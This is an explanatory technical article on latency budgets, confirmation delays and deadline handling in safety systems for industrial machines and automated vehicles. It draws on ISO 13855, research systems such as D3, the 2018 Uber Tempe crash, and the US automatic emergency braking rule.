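For industrial machinery, engineers usually start from the time the machine needs to stop and calculate how far away it must detect a person. The international standard ISO 13855 sets out the method. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

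S = K × T + D_DS + Z

The separation distance *S* is the minimum distance between the point of detection and the hazard. *K* is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. *T* is the overall response time, from detection until the machine no longer poses the danger, including its stopping time. *D_DS* is how far someone can reach past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor reacts, and *Z* covers other allowances, such as measurement errors.

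The German accident insurers' association works through an example in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). A camera or laser scanner above an industrial robot watches for people walking towards it, and the robot stops within 0.3 seconds of detection. A person walks 480 mm in that time. The rest of the distance depends mostly on the smallest object that the sensor detects reliably:

| Smallest object detected | Walking distance | Reach | Other allowances | Separation distance |
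|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that can detect objects as small as 55 mm typically detects an arm once the elbow enters the zone, so only the forearm and hand can get past it. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 mm, engineers have to assume that a whole outstretched arm can get past.

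The finer sensor shortens the separation distance by 477 mm, almost as far as a person walks in 0.3 seconds. It could therefore take nearly 0.3 seconds longer to respond without needing more space than the coarser one. In this case, the added accuracy justifies a considerable delay, provided that engineers measure the delay and include it when they calculate the distance.

The standard applies to people aged 14 or over and does not cover running, jumping or falling. In 0.3 seconds, someone running at 4 m/s would travel 1.2 metres, compared with 0.48 metres at walking speed. Engineers can't assume walking speed on an open building site, where people may run or trip.

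Vehicles and mobile machines also move towards the person. The 2024 edition added a calculation for machines that may meet people from any direction, and Pilz describes the extra term for the machine's own travel. Suppose an automated loader drives at 1 m/s, its safety system responds in 0.3 seconds and it then stops in 0.5 seconds. The loader travels 0.55 metres before stopping, while the person walks 1.28 metres, so the two must start at least 1.83 metres apart, before any allowances. If the computer takes another 0.3 seconds, that distance grows by 0.78 metres, because both keep moving at full speed.

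### Budgets that change with the scene

A car that always uses its shortest latency budget is less accurate than it could be, because most of the time it has longer to decide. In 2022, two projects explored how to adjust the budget as the car drives.

*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate latency budget for each road user around the car. The method starts with a latency of one second and checks whether the car could still brake in time, given where the other road user is likely to be. If not, it shortens the latency in steps of 33 ms until the car can avoid a collision. The calculation includes safety margins and the time needed to confirm a detection. Each camera then gets the shortest budget among the road users in its view.

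In one simulated scenario, the car drove at 40 mph behind another vehicle, which changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle. At the tightest moments, the front camera had a latency budget of 167 ms, while the side cameras had 500 ms or more. Across nine scenarios, the car needed to process at most 36% of the frames it would process at a fixed 30 per second. Hsiao and colleagues checked the estimated frame rates by running the car at different rates, and the estimates were always high enough to avoid a collision.

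The method doesn't account for hidden or undetected objects, a problem its developers left for future work. A side camera that processes two frames a second may be fast enough for a car it already tracks, but it will take longer to find a new cyclist. The saved computing power is therefore safe to use elsewhere only if the system still looks for new objects often enough.

The other project, *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022), also accounted for the fact that more accurate detectors can see farther. In a test with a replica pedestrian, a slow, more accurate detector recognized the figure at 72 metres and a fast one at 40 metres. At 7 m/s, the car needed 7.7 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 with the slow one, so if someone steps out 10 metres ahead, only the fast detector lets it stop in time. At 17 m/s, the car needed 43 metres with the fast detector, more than the distance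 at which it recognized the pedestrian. With the slow detector, the car would need about 52 metres, assuming the same extra delay, and would stop with 20 metres to spare. When the view is clear, the slower detector is therefore the better choice at higher speed, even though higher speed shortens the latency budget for any given distance.

D3 uses the car's speed and the predicted paths of other road users to set an end-to-end deadline. It then divides the deadline among the components, based on the measured runtime and accuracy of each version of each component. When the deadline gets shorter, the detector switches to a faster network.

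Gog and colleagues tested this at 12 m/s in their simulated truck scenario, where a person steps out 20 metres ahead. With a fixed 200 ms deadline, the car avoided the person. It crashed with longer deadlines because it reacted too late, and with a 125 ms deadline because the less accurate detector didn't detect the person until they were 12 metres away. In a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle, the slower, more accurate settings did better. D3 handled both cases at these speeds by changing its deadlines.

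Over 50 km of deliberately difficult simulated driving, the car with changing deadlines had 25 collisions, compared with 78 when its components ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case running times. The project reports this as a 68% reduction. Compared with the best fixed deadline, which led to 34 collisions, changing the deadline with the scene reduced collisions by 26%.

More recent work tries to make the delay more predictable. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe PP-DNN, a system for cars that run several neural networks on the same images and merge the results. It processes only frames that differ enough from earlier ones or seem important for safety, concentrates on the relevant parts of those frames, and predicts the results for the rest. It also skips a frame for any network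 that has fallen too far behind, where the limit is, for example, six frames with a 200 ms budget and 30 frames a second.

On recorded street video, PP-DNN reduced the average time from image to merged result from 1,989 ms to 349 ms. The difference between the fastest and slowest results shrank from 1,640 ms to 607 ms. Skipping old frames alone brought the average down to 434 ms, while the networks ran at almost the same speed as before. Most of the original delay came from images waiting in a queue.

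PP-DNN still falls short of what a car needs. Its average delay is well above the 200 ms in the example, and its slowest result took 666 ms. Its object detector also found only 42% of the objects it would have found by processing every frame without a time limit, although this was up from 15%. With frame skipping alone, the figure was 56%, so the extra techniques reduced the average delay but made the detector miss more objects.

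### Why an average is not enough

A latency budget limits each response, so a system with a good average latency can still respond dangerously late. For the vehicle that He and Shi timed, the mean latency allows a speed of 67 km/h with 40 metres of clear road. The 99th-percentile latency allows 58 km/h, and the slowest measured run allows 52 km/h.

If slow runs occurred at random, a car driving at 58 km/h would react too late to about one in 100 sudden obstacles. The real rate could be higher, because slow runs are more common in crowded scenes. In data from cars running Baidu's Apollo driving software, Gog and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile latency of perception was 3.3 times the mean. They traced the variation partly to the number of traffic lights in view.

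The radar drone was also occasionally slow to decide. One decision, made while it hovered in the dark, took 220 ms, compared with the indoor median of 61 ms. At the closing speed of 4.6 m/s, that decision time alone added a metre to the critical distance.

Published tail-latency figures need checking too. Liu and colleagues report a 99th-percentile delay of 815 ms for their original system, which can't be right if the average was 1,989 ms. The ranges they report are more consistent with the averages.

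Engineers who divide a latency budget among components have to measure the delay along the whole path from sensor to brakes, as well as the delay in each part. If six components each meet their own deadline in 99% of runs, and their delays are independent, all six meet their deadlines in only 94% of runs.

Engineers also need enough measurements. When they measure a machine's response time under ISO 13855, they use the highest of ten values, according to Pilz. That is reasonable for a mechanical brake that takes about the same time at every stop. For a neural network whose running time depends on the scene, ten runs have less than a 10% chance of including a delay that occurs once in 100 runs.

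Gog and colleagues point out that budgeting for the slowest conceivable run also leaves the computer idle much of the time, when it could be running a more accurate model. D3 instead sets a deadline that the software usually meets and prepares a quick substitute answer for the runs that miss it. The car has to produce that substitute within the same stopping budget, so the deadline must leave time for it.

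## Waiting for confirmation before braking or swerving

Some of the delay before a machine brakes or swerves is deliberate. When a detector reports an obstacle, the software often checks whether later frames show it too before acting, because a detection in a single frame may be a reflection, a shadow or sensor noise. This confirmation delay is in addition to the time needed to process each frame. It made up part of the radar drone's decision time.

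Designers accept the delay because false activations can cause rear-end collisions and reduce drivers' trust in the system. *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019) describes a system that warns drivers about possible collisions, and points out that drivers who get too many false warnings may ignore later ones or switch the system off.

In some settings, waiting for confirmation adds no safety. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) analyses a simplified car that meets only stationary obstacles. False detections could make it brake and reverse forever, which would make it useless but not unsafe. It could therefore brake safely at the first detection, which a car with traffic behind it can't do.

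### Three frames in a row

Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second, and its detector reports an obstacle in 90% of frames that show one and 1% of frames that don't. On an empty road, a car that braked at every detection would brake unnecessarily about once every ten seconds.

Suppose the software brakes only after detections in three consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of three false detections in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The car would then brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours.

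However, the detector finds a real obstacle in all of the first three frames only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even then, the car brakes 0.2 seconds after the first detection, having travelled another 4 metres at 20 m/s. If the detector misses the obstacle in a frame, the count starts again. Half a second after the first frame, about 5% of real obstacles would still be unconfirmed.

An M-of-N rule is more forgiving. It requires detections in at least M of the last N frames, so one miss doesn't reset the count. With the same detector and independent frames, the rules compare as follows:

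| Rule | Time between false activations | Real obstacles confirmed within 0.2 s | Within 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 10 seconds | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Two of three | 8.5 minutes | 97% | 99.7% |
| Three of five | 5 hours | 73% | 99% |
| Three in a row | 28 hours | 73% | 87% |

How much this matters depends on how many frames the car gets before it has to brake. *Self-driving car safety quantification* compares the distance a car travels between frames with the buffer, the stretch of road in which it can still start braking in time. At 20 m/s and 10 frames a second, a 12-metre buffer gives the car six frames. Within those six frames, the three-in-a-row rule would fail to confirm about one real obstacle in 20, and the three-of-five rule about one in 240.

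A car can also make time for confirmation by driving more slowly. With 40 metres of clear road and a total delay of 0.6 seconds, roughly that of a car with the Sony Honda computer, it can stop in time from about 71 km/h on a dry road. If confirmation adds another 0.2 seconds, that speed drops to about 67 km/h. The 4 km/h reduction is small, given that confirmation would remove almost all of the false activations if the frames really are independent.

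### Why real frames are not independent

False detections in consecutive frames usually aren't independent. Two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart show almost the same scene, so if a patch of sunlight looks like a pedestrian in one, it will probably look like a pedestrian in the other. If the chance of a false detection is 1% in the first frame and each one has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. That is 2,500 times the probability for independent frames, which is one in a million.

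Whether waiting for more frames helps depends on what causes the error. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, gives the example of a car that turns left across oncoming traffic and gets an oncoming car's position wrong in several frames. If rain or snow disturbs the sensor, the errors can count as independent. If the oncoming car's reflective surface causes them, the problem continues in every frame. In that case, more frames add delay but almost no evidence, and a second type of sensor that fails for different reasons would probably help more.

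Missed detections cluster too. Suppose the detector still finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames overall, but has a 98% chance of finding it in a frame if it found it in the previous one. It finds the obstacle in all of a given three consecutive frames 86% of the time, which is better than before. But once it loses the obstacle, it takes an average of 5.6 frames, or more than half a second, to find it again.

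Gaps in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with imperfect perception. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect.

Trackers therefore usually keep an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car, and the tracker drops the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A longer memory would cover longer gaps in detection, but the tracker would also keep false objects for longer.

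### Wald's sequential test

An M-of-N rule counts every detection equally, whether the detector's confidence was very high or barely over its threshold. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that weighs each observation and, after each one, either stops or continues.

The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations so far if there is a hazard, divided by their probability if there is none. With the example detector, each detection multiplies the ratio by 90 (0.9 ÷ 0.01), and each frame without a detection divides it by about 10 (0.99 ÷ 0.1).

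There are two thresholds. The car brakes if the ratio rises to *A* and dismisses the hazard if it falls to *B*. Between the two, it waits for another frame. If α is the acceptable probability of braking for nothing and β is the acceptable probability of dismissing a real hazard, the thresholds are approximately:

A = (1 − β) ÷ α

B = β ÷ (1 − α)

With α at one in 50,000 and β at one in 500, *A* is 49,900 and *B* is 0.002. Three detections in a row bring the ratio to 729,000, so the car brakes. If the detector misses the second frame, the ratio after four frames is about 74,000, and the car brakes one frame later. Three misses in a row bring the ratio down to 0.001, so the software dismisses the hazard.

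For independent observations, no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average. Individual waits can still be long, because the ratio can stay between the thresholds for many frames if the detector finds a faint object in only about a third of them. The test also gives every frame of waiting the same weight, although waiting is much more dangerous when the obstacle is 30 metres away than when it is 100 metres away.

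### When to stop waiting

A moving machine should wait for more evidence only while the expected benefit of waiting exceeds the expected harm. For a car, the benefit is that another frame may reveal a false alarm and prevent unnecessary braking or swerving. The harm is that the car starts braking later if the hazard is real.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the harm of a false activation, and *D* the extra harm of starting to brake one frame later for a real hazard. If the next frame would almost always expose a false alarm, the car should wait while (1 − *p*) × *F* is greater than *p* × *D*. It should therefore brake once:

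p > F ÷ (F + D)

*D* depends on the distance to the obstacle. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 100 metres away, waiting one more frame makes almost no difference. At 29 metres, where the car can only just stop in time, the same wait leads to a collision at 19 km/h.

To see how this changes the evidence needed, suppose the odds of a real hazard are 1 to 10,000 before any detection. Each detection multiplies the odds by 90, so the probability rises to 0.9% after one detection, 45% after two and 99% after three. The table uses invented values for the harm of delay, with one false activation counting as 1:

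| Harm of waiting one more frame, if the hazard is real | Brake above this probability | Detections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (distant obstacle) | 91% | Three |
| 10 (closer) | 9% | Two |
| 200 (very close) | 0.5% | One |

The car brakes after one detection of a very close obstacle, even though more than 99% of such alarms are false. This is the right choice only if the harms are as unequal as in the last row and such alarms are rare enough for drivers to tolerate. Engineers have no agreed way to put numbers on these harms, so the rule is more useful for showing how a threshold should change with distance than for setting its exact value.

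*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple version of this idea to a backup braking system for an experimental vehicle. A separate LiDAR near the ground monitors the strip of road that the car's body will pass through. The car normally brakes only after an object has stayed in the danger zone for a set number of scans. But if the object is already close and blocks enough of the strip, the car brakes at once, even if the tracker has not yet estimated the object's speed.

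For objects with a reliable speed estimate, the software also predicts whether they will still be in the way when the car arrives. It brakes if it keeps predicting an obstruction over several scans and braking has become urgent. Pan and colleagues tested the braking decisions in simulation, which can't show how often the shortcut for close objects would cause false activations on real roads.

Sometimes a machine can wait safely for a long time, and the delay is mostly an inconvenience. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers a car at a junction, waiting to turn left across traffic that it can't fully see. The car turns once it has seen no oncoming vehicles for long enough to reject the hypothesis that traffic is coming. The waiting time is (1 ÷ λ) × ln(1 ÷ α), where λ is the highest assumed rate of oncoming vehicles and α is the accepted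 probability of error. With a collision limit based on a San Francisco junction that had 10 left-turn crashes between 2011 and 2017, the car would have to wait 443 seconds, or more than seven minutes, and would block the junction for several cycles of the traffic lights.

### Braking gently while the evidence comes in

A car can brake gently while it checks whether an obstacle is real, rather than keeping its speed or braking as hard as it can. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s and the detector reports a possible obstacle 60 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed for one second while it gathers evidence, it has about 0.6 seconds left before it must brake at 7 m/s² to stop in time. If it slows at 2 m/s² during that second, it has about 1.0 second left.

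If the alarm is false, the car has lost only about 7 km/h, and a driver behind has had time to react. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considers unneeded braking below 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², unlikely to cause a crash. Gentle braking can therefore be better than waiting, because it preserves time, and better than full braking, because a false alarm does little harm.

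*V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians* (2023) applies this to pedestrians hidden behind other vehicles. At every time step, the simulated car recalculates its braking pressure based on the time left before a collision. When there is plenty of time, the car brakes only slightly, so it is less likely to have to brake hard later, which could endanger the car behind.

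Gentle braking helps much less when the obstacle first appears nearby. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead has almost no time for anything but full braking.

A fast car can wait longer for confirmation before swerving than before braking. Carmakers told NHTSA that avoiding an obstacle at 35 km/h takes roughly 0.6 seconds by either steering or braking, and that braking takes longer than steering above that speed. But a needless swerve may take the car off the road or into another vehicle, so *F* is larger and the car needs more evidence, including evidence that the next lane is free. NHTSA concluded that braking within the lane is usually the safest response.

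### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software misjudged her path and waited before acting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an operator behind the wheel. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

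The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification repeatedly:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
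| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

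At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software recognized an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or braking that changed faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk).

The software then began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about rear-end collisions. In the previous year and a half, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though this can happen without false braking.

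When the one-second wait ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when action suppression began. She looked down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and did not brake until after the impact.

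The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, all of which resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

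### How much harm came from the delay

The wrong classifications and the one-second delay did different kinds of harm. From 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its own limits on braking and jerk. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it could have stopped in time within those limits until a little over two seconds before impact. The wrong classifications and discarded tracking history used up that time.

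The car was a little over 20 metres from her when the software recognized the emergency. Removing action suppression alone would have made only a modest difference, because the jerk limit forced braking to build up gradually. The car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

Removing the braking limits as well would have made a much larger difference. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard as soon as it recognized the emergency, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 15 to 20 mph. These rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that the delay was most harmful when combined with the limits on braking.

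A simulation by Volvo supports the same conclusion. The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. It slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

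Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It therefore shows what prompt, hard braking could have achieved after a correct detection, but not whether Volvo's real sensors would have recognized her in time at night.

Uber's fixed delay was also the opposite of what the stopping rule calls for, because it started only once the danger was close and each further frame of waiting added a lot of risk. If the software had kept the tracking history, it could have gathered the same evidence several seconds earlier, when waiting added little risk. Uber later changed the software to keep that history after a reclassification and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

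### How US rules test for both kinds of error

The same tradeoff applies to automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars. Drivers often call its false activations phantom braking. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks and includes tests for both missed braking and false activation.

In the tests for missed braking, a car approaches a stopped, slower or braking vehicle, or a pedestrian mannequin, and must avoid touching it. The vehicle tests go up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake and up to 100 km/h if the driver does. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark. The car must pass every run NHTSA carries out.

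There are two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks, which can confuse some sensors. In the other, it drives between two cars parked in the lanes on either side. In both, AEB must not add more than 0.25 g of braking.

NHTSA acknowledges that these two tests are only a baseline. A car that braked hard for one in 20 steel plates would still pass a single run 95% of the time, and most causes of phantom braking don't involve plates or parked cars. NHTSA can also treat frequent false activations as a safety defect, but usually after the cars are on the road.

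### What carmakers objected to

Carmakers' main objection was that the no-contact requirement would cause more phantom braking. To avoid any contact at high speed, a car has to start braking earlier, when a collision is less certain. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian made this argument about a test in which two cars travel at up to 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the front one brakes at up to 0.5 g.

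If the front car immediately began braking at 0.5 g and the rear car could brake at 7 m/s², the rear car would have about 1.2 seconds to start braking, which is enough time for a few confirming frames. Distinguishing hard braking from a light touch of the brakes is harder, because the gap shrinks by only about 60 centimetres in the first half-second.

Carmakers proposed allowing some low-speed impacts. For pedestrians, their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, suggested requiring no contact when the car travels at up to 30 km/h and allowing an impact at up to 25 km/h when it travels faster. For a car that approaches at 60 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s², this would allow braking to start about 0.2 seconds later, the time needed for three-frame confirmation in the earlier example. However, cars would hit some pedestrians they could have avoided. NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying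 hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed.

Ford said an internal study in Germany had found more rear-end collisions when AEB braked at speed differences above 60 km/h. Ford didn't provide the data, so NHTSA couldn't assess the claim. Carmakers and suppliers also objected to the false activation tests, arguing that two scenarios don't represent real driving and that a manufacturer could program a car to pass them. NHTSA replied that it should still test some situations even though it couldn't test them all.

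To show that the braking requirements were achievable, NHTSA pointed to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, which avoided every collision with a stopped or slower vehicle at the required speeds. In the hardest test with a braking vehicle, it avoided contact in two of five runs and hit the other vehicle at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. The technology was therefore close to meeting the requirements, but a car with these results would still fail. The results are also weak evidence of how often a car tuned to pass would brake unnecessarily in everyday traffic.

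In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) rejected petitions to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, to let a car pass despite some failed runs (for example, with five successes in seven), and to permit an off switch. Allowing contact at up to 10 km/h would have added little time for confirmation, since a car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² could have started braking only about 25 ms later. Allowing some failed runs would have made more difference, because a car that avoids contact in 95% of runs has only a 36% chance of avoiding it in all of 20 runs.

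NHTSA also cited rapid progress in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 models.

### Where the rule stands

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

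On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension is still a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after its official publication, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents it as settled. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also requesting data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, which reopens the carmakers' main objection.

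*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The dispute is about how well AEB must work, since nearly all new cars already have it. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, December 2, 2026) announced that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge had fulfilled their commitment to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. That pledge was much less demanding. A car could meet it by cutting its speed by an average of 16 km/h in a single test at no more than 40 km/h, even if it still hit the vehicle in front.

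## What the machine does when an answer misses its deadline

A confirmation delay is deliberate, but an answer can also be late because the scene is crowded, a message is stuck in a queue or another program is using the processor. The machine keeps moving while it waits, so engineers have to decide in advance how it will detect the delay and what it will do without the answer.

### How the software notices

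If every result carries the time when the sensor took the original reading, the controller can subtract that timestamp from the current time to get the result's age. This works only if all the computers' clocks agree. If the camera's clock runs 200 ms ahead, a plan that is 300 ms old appears to be only 100 ms old. If the timestamp records when a program sent its message, rather than when the shutter opened, the calculated age leaves out any delay before the message was sent.

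A sequence counter goes up by one with each message. A gap in the numbers means a message got lost, and a repeated number means the sender sent the same message again, perhaps because it has frozen.

A watchdog timer counts down and restarts whenever a new output arrives. If it reaches zero, it triggers a response such as braking. This catches a crashed program, which sends nothing for the controller to check. But a watchdog doesn't catch outputs that arrive regularly but are based on old data. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an electric van that stopped if no new plan arrived for 2.2 seconds. One slow driving model sent a plan about every 1.5 seconds, which was often enough to keep the van moving. But the image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 seconds old, and sometimes almost 3. A controller therefore also needs to check the age of the data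 behind each output.

ERDOS, the software on which Gog and colleagues built their D3 system, uses timestamps, message counts and timers. It starts a timer when a component receives its first input for a given moment. If the timer runs out before the component produces its output, ERDOS starts a substitute program about 0.1 ms later.

ERDOS can also time the gap between inputs. In one example, if no new traffic light results arrive within 30 ms of the last set, the planner goes ahead with the obstacles alone. The plan comes out on time, but it could take the car through a red light unless the planner remembers the light's last colour.

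### Repeating the last command

When a computation misses its deadline, the software must either stop it or let it finish. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes two common strategies. "Kill" ends the late computation at once, so the next one can start on time with fresh data. "Skip-Next" lets it continue into the next cycle and doesn't start a new one until the late one finishes. Kill frees the processor, but a program that always needs longer than its deadline will never produce an answer. Skip-Next does produce one, though it is based on older data.

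When an answer is late, the steering and brakes still need a command. One option, called command hold, is to repeat the last command. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, also describes setting the command to zero. That may be sensible for a winch motor, but zero steering would send a car on a bend straight off the road.

Command hold assumes that the right command changes little during the delay. Some systems rely on this assumption even in normal operation. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes LMDrive, a driving model that takes 89 ms per run in a simulator that advances in 50 ms steps. LMDrive therefore runs at every second step and repeats its last command in between.

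Repeating the last command briefly usually does little harm, but the error grows with the square of the time. If a car comes out of a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and holds its steering angle for half a second after the road straightens, it ends up 25 centimetres off its path. After two seconds it is about 4 metres off, more than the width of a lane. Weng and Yun's simulated car also held its commands, and it collided much more often with delays of 150 ms or more.

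### Following the last plan

In plan tracking, the controller keeps following the last plan instead of repeating the last command. It keeps measuring the car's position and speed and steers the car back towards the planned path. In the same bend, that path includes the point where the road straightens, so the car straightens there even if no new plan has arrived.

Huang and colleagues show mathematically why this helps. If the controller reliably shrinks any deviation from the path, the added harm from a delay is at most proportional to how much the plan would have changed during the delay. With command hold, the error keeps growing throughout the delay. In turns, though, one model's plans shifted by an average of 1.36 metres in half a second, measured at the point on the path where they differed most.

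Plan tracking assumes that the rest of the world still matches the plan. If a pedestrian steps into the road after the camera took its image, the controller will accurately follow the old path towards them.

The controller also has to account for how far along the plan the car already is. Huang and colleagues fed late plans to a simulated car whose controller was designed for plans that start at the car's current position. The first points of each plan were already behind the car, so the path doubled back on itself. The car covered only 7% of the route length and collided on every route. Two other versions failed before completing a single route. Adding plan tracking to an existing system may therefore require changes to the controller as well as to the model that produces the plans.

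### Using a rougher answer

An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer quickly and improves it until time runs out. For example, a car's planner can first find a coarse path around an obstacle and then smooth it. At the deadline, the car uses the best path found so far.

Most neural networks produce nothing useful until they finish. Engineers can run a fast, less accurate network alongside the slow one and use the fast network's result if the slow one is late, but the two then have to share computing power. When Gog and colleagues changed the deadlines every second, their anytime planner used all the time it was given. The detector, which could only switch between complete networks of different sizes, often left some of its time unused.

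These methods work only when the rough answer is safe to act on, and sometimes it isn't. The planner's coarsest settings could produce paths the car couldn't follow, and a fast detector may miss the obstacle.

ERDOS can also let the slow computation continue after sending out a substitute answer. The next cycle can then build on the more accurate result, which prevents one late answer from causing a series of poor ones.

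In D3's 50 km simulated drive, the car missed 0.6% of its end-to-end deadlines without substitute answers and none with them. But the best version with enforced, fixed deadlines had 34 collisions and the best version without enforcement had 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed deadlines probably caused few of the collisions in this test.

### Switching to a fallback or stopping

If a car misses several deadlines, it can switch to a simpler system that only brakes or pulls over. In ERDOS, this also happens if the program that sets the deadlines is late. When the simpler system takes over, it needs things such as recent sensor data and enough room to stop. If it runs on the same overloaded processor as the main system, it will probably be late too.

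A simple way to make a car stop when its next command is late is to give every command an expiry time. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) did this in *DrivingBench*, where general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre cone course in an empty car park. Each command set the steering, the speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. A new command replaced the old one immediately, and if none came before the duration ran out, the car braked. The software also gave the models the age of each image.

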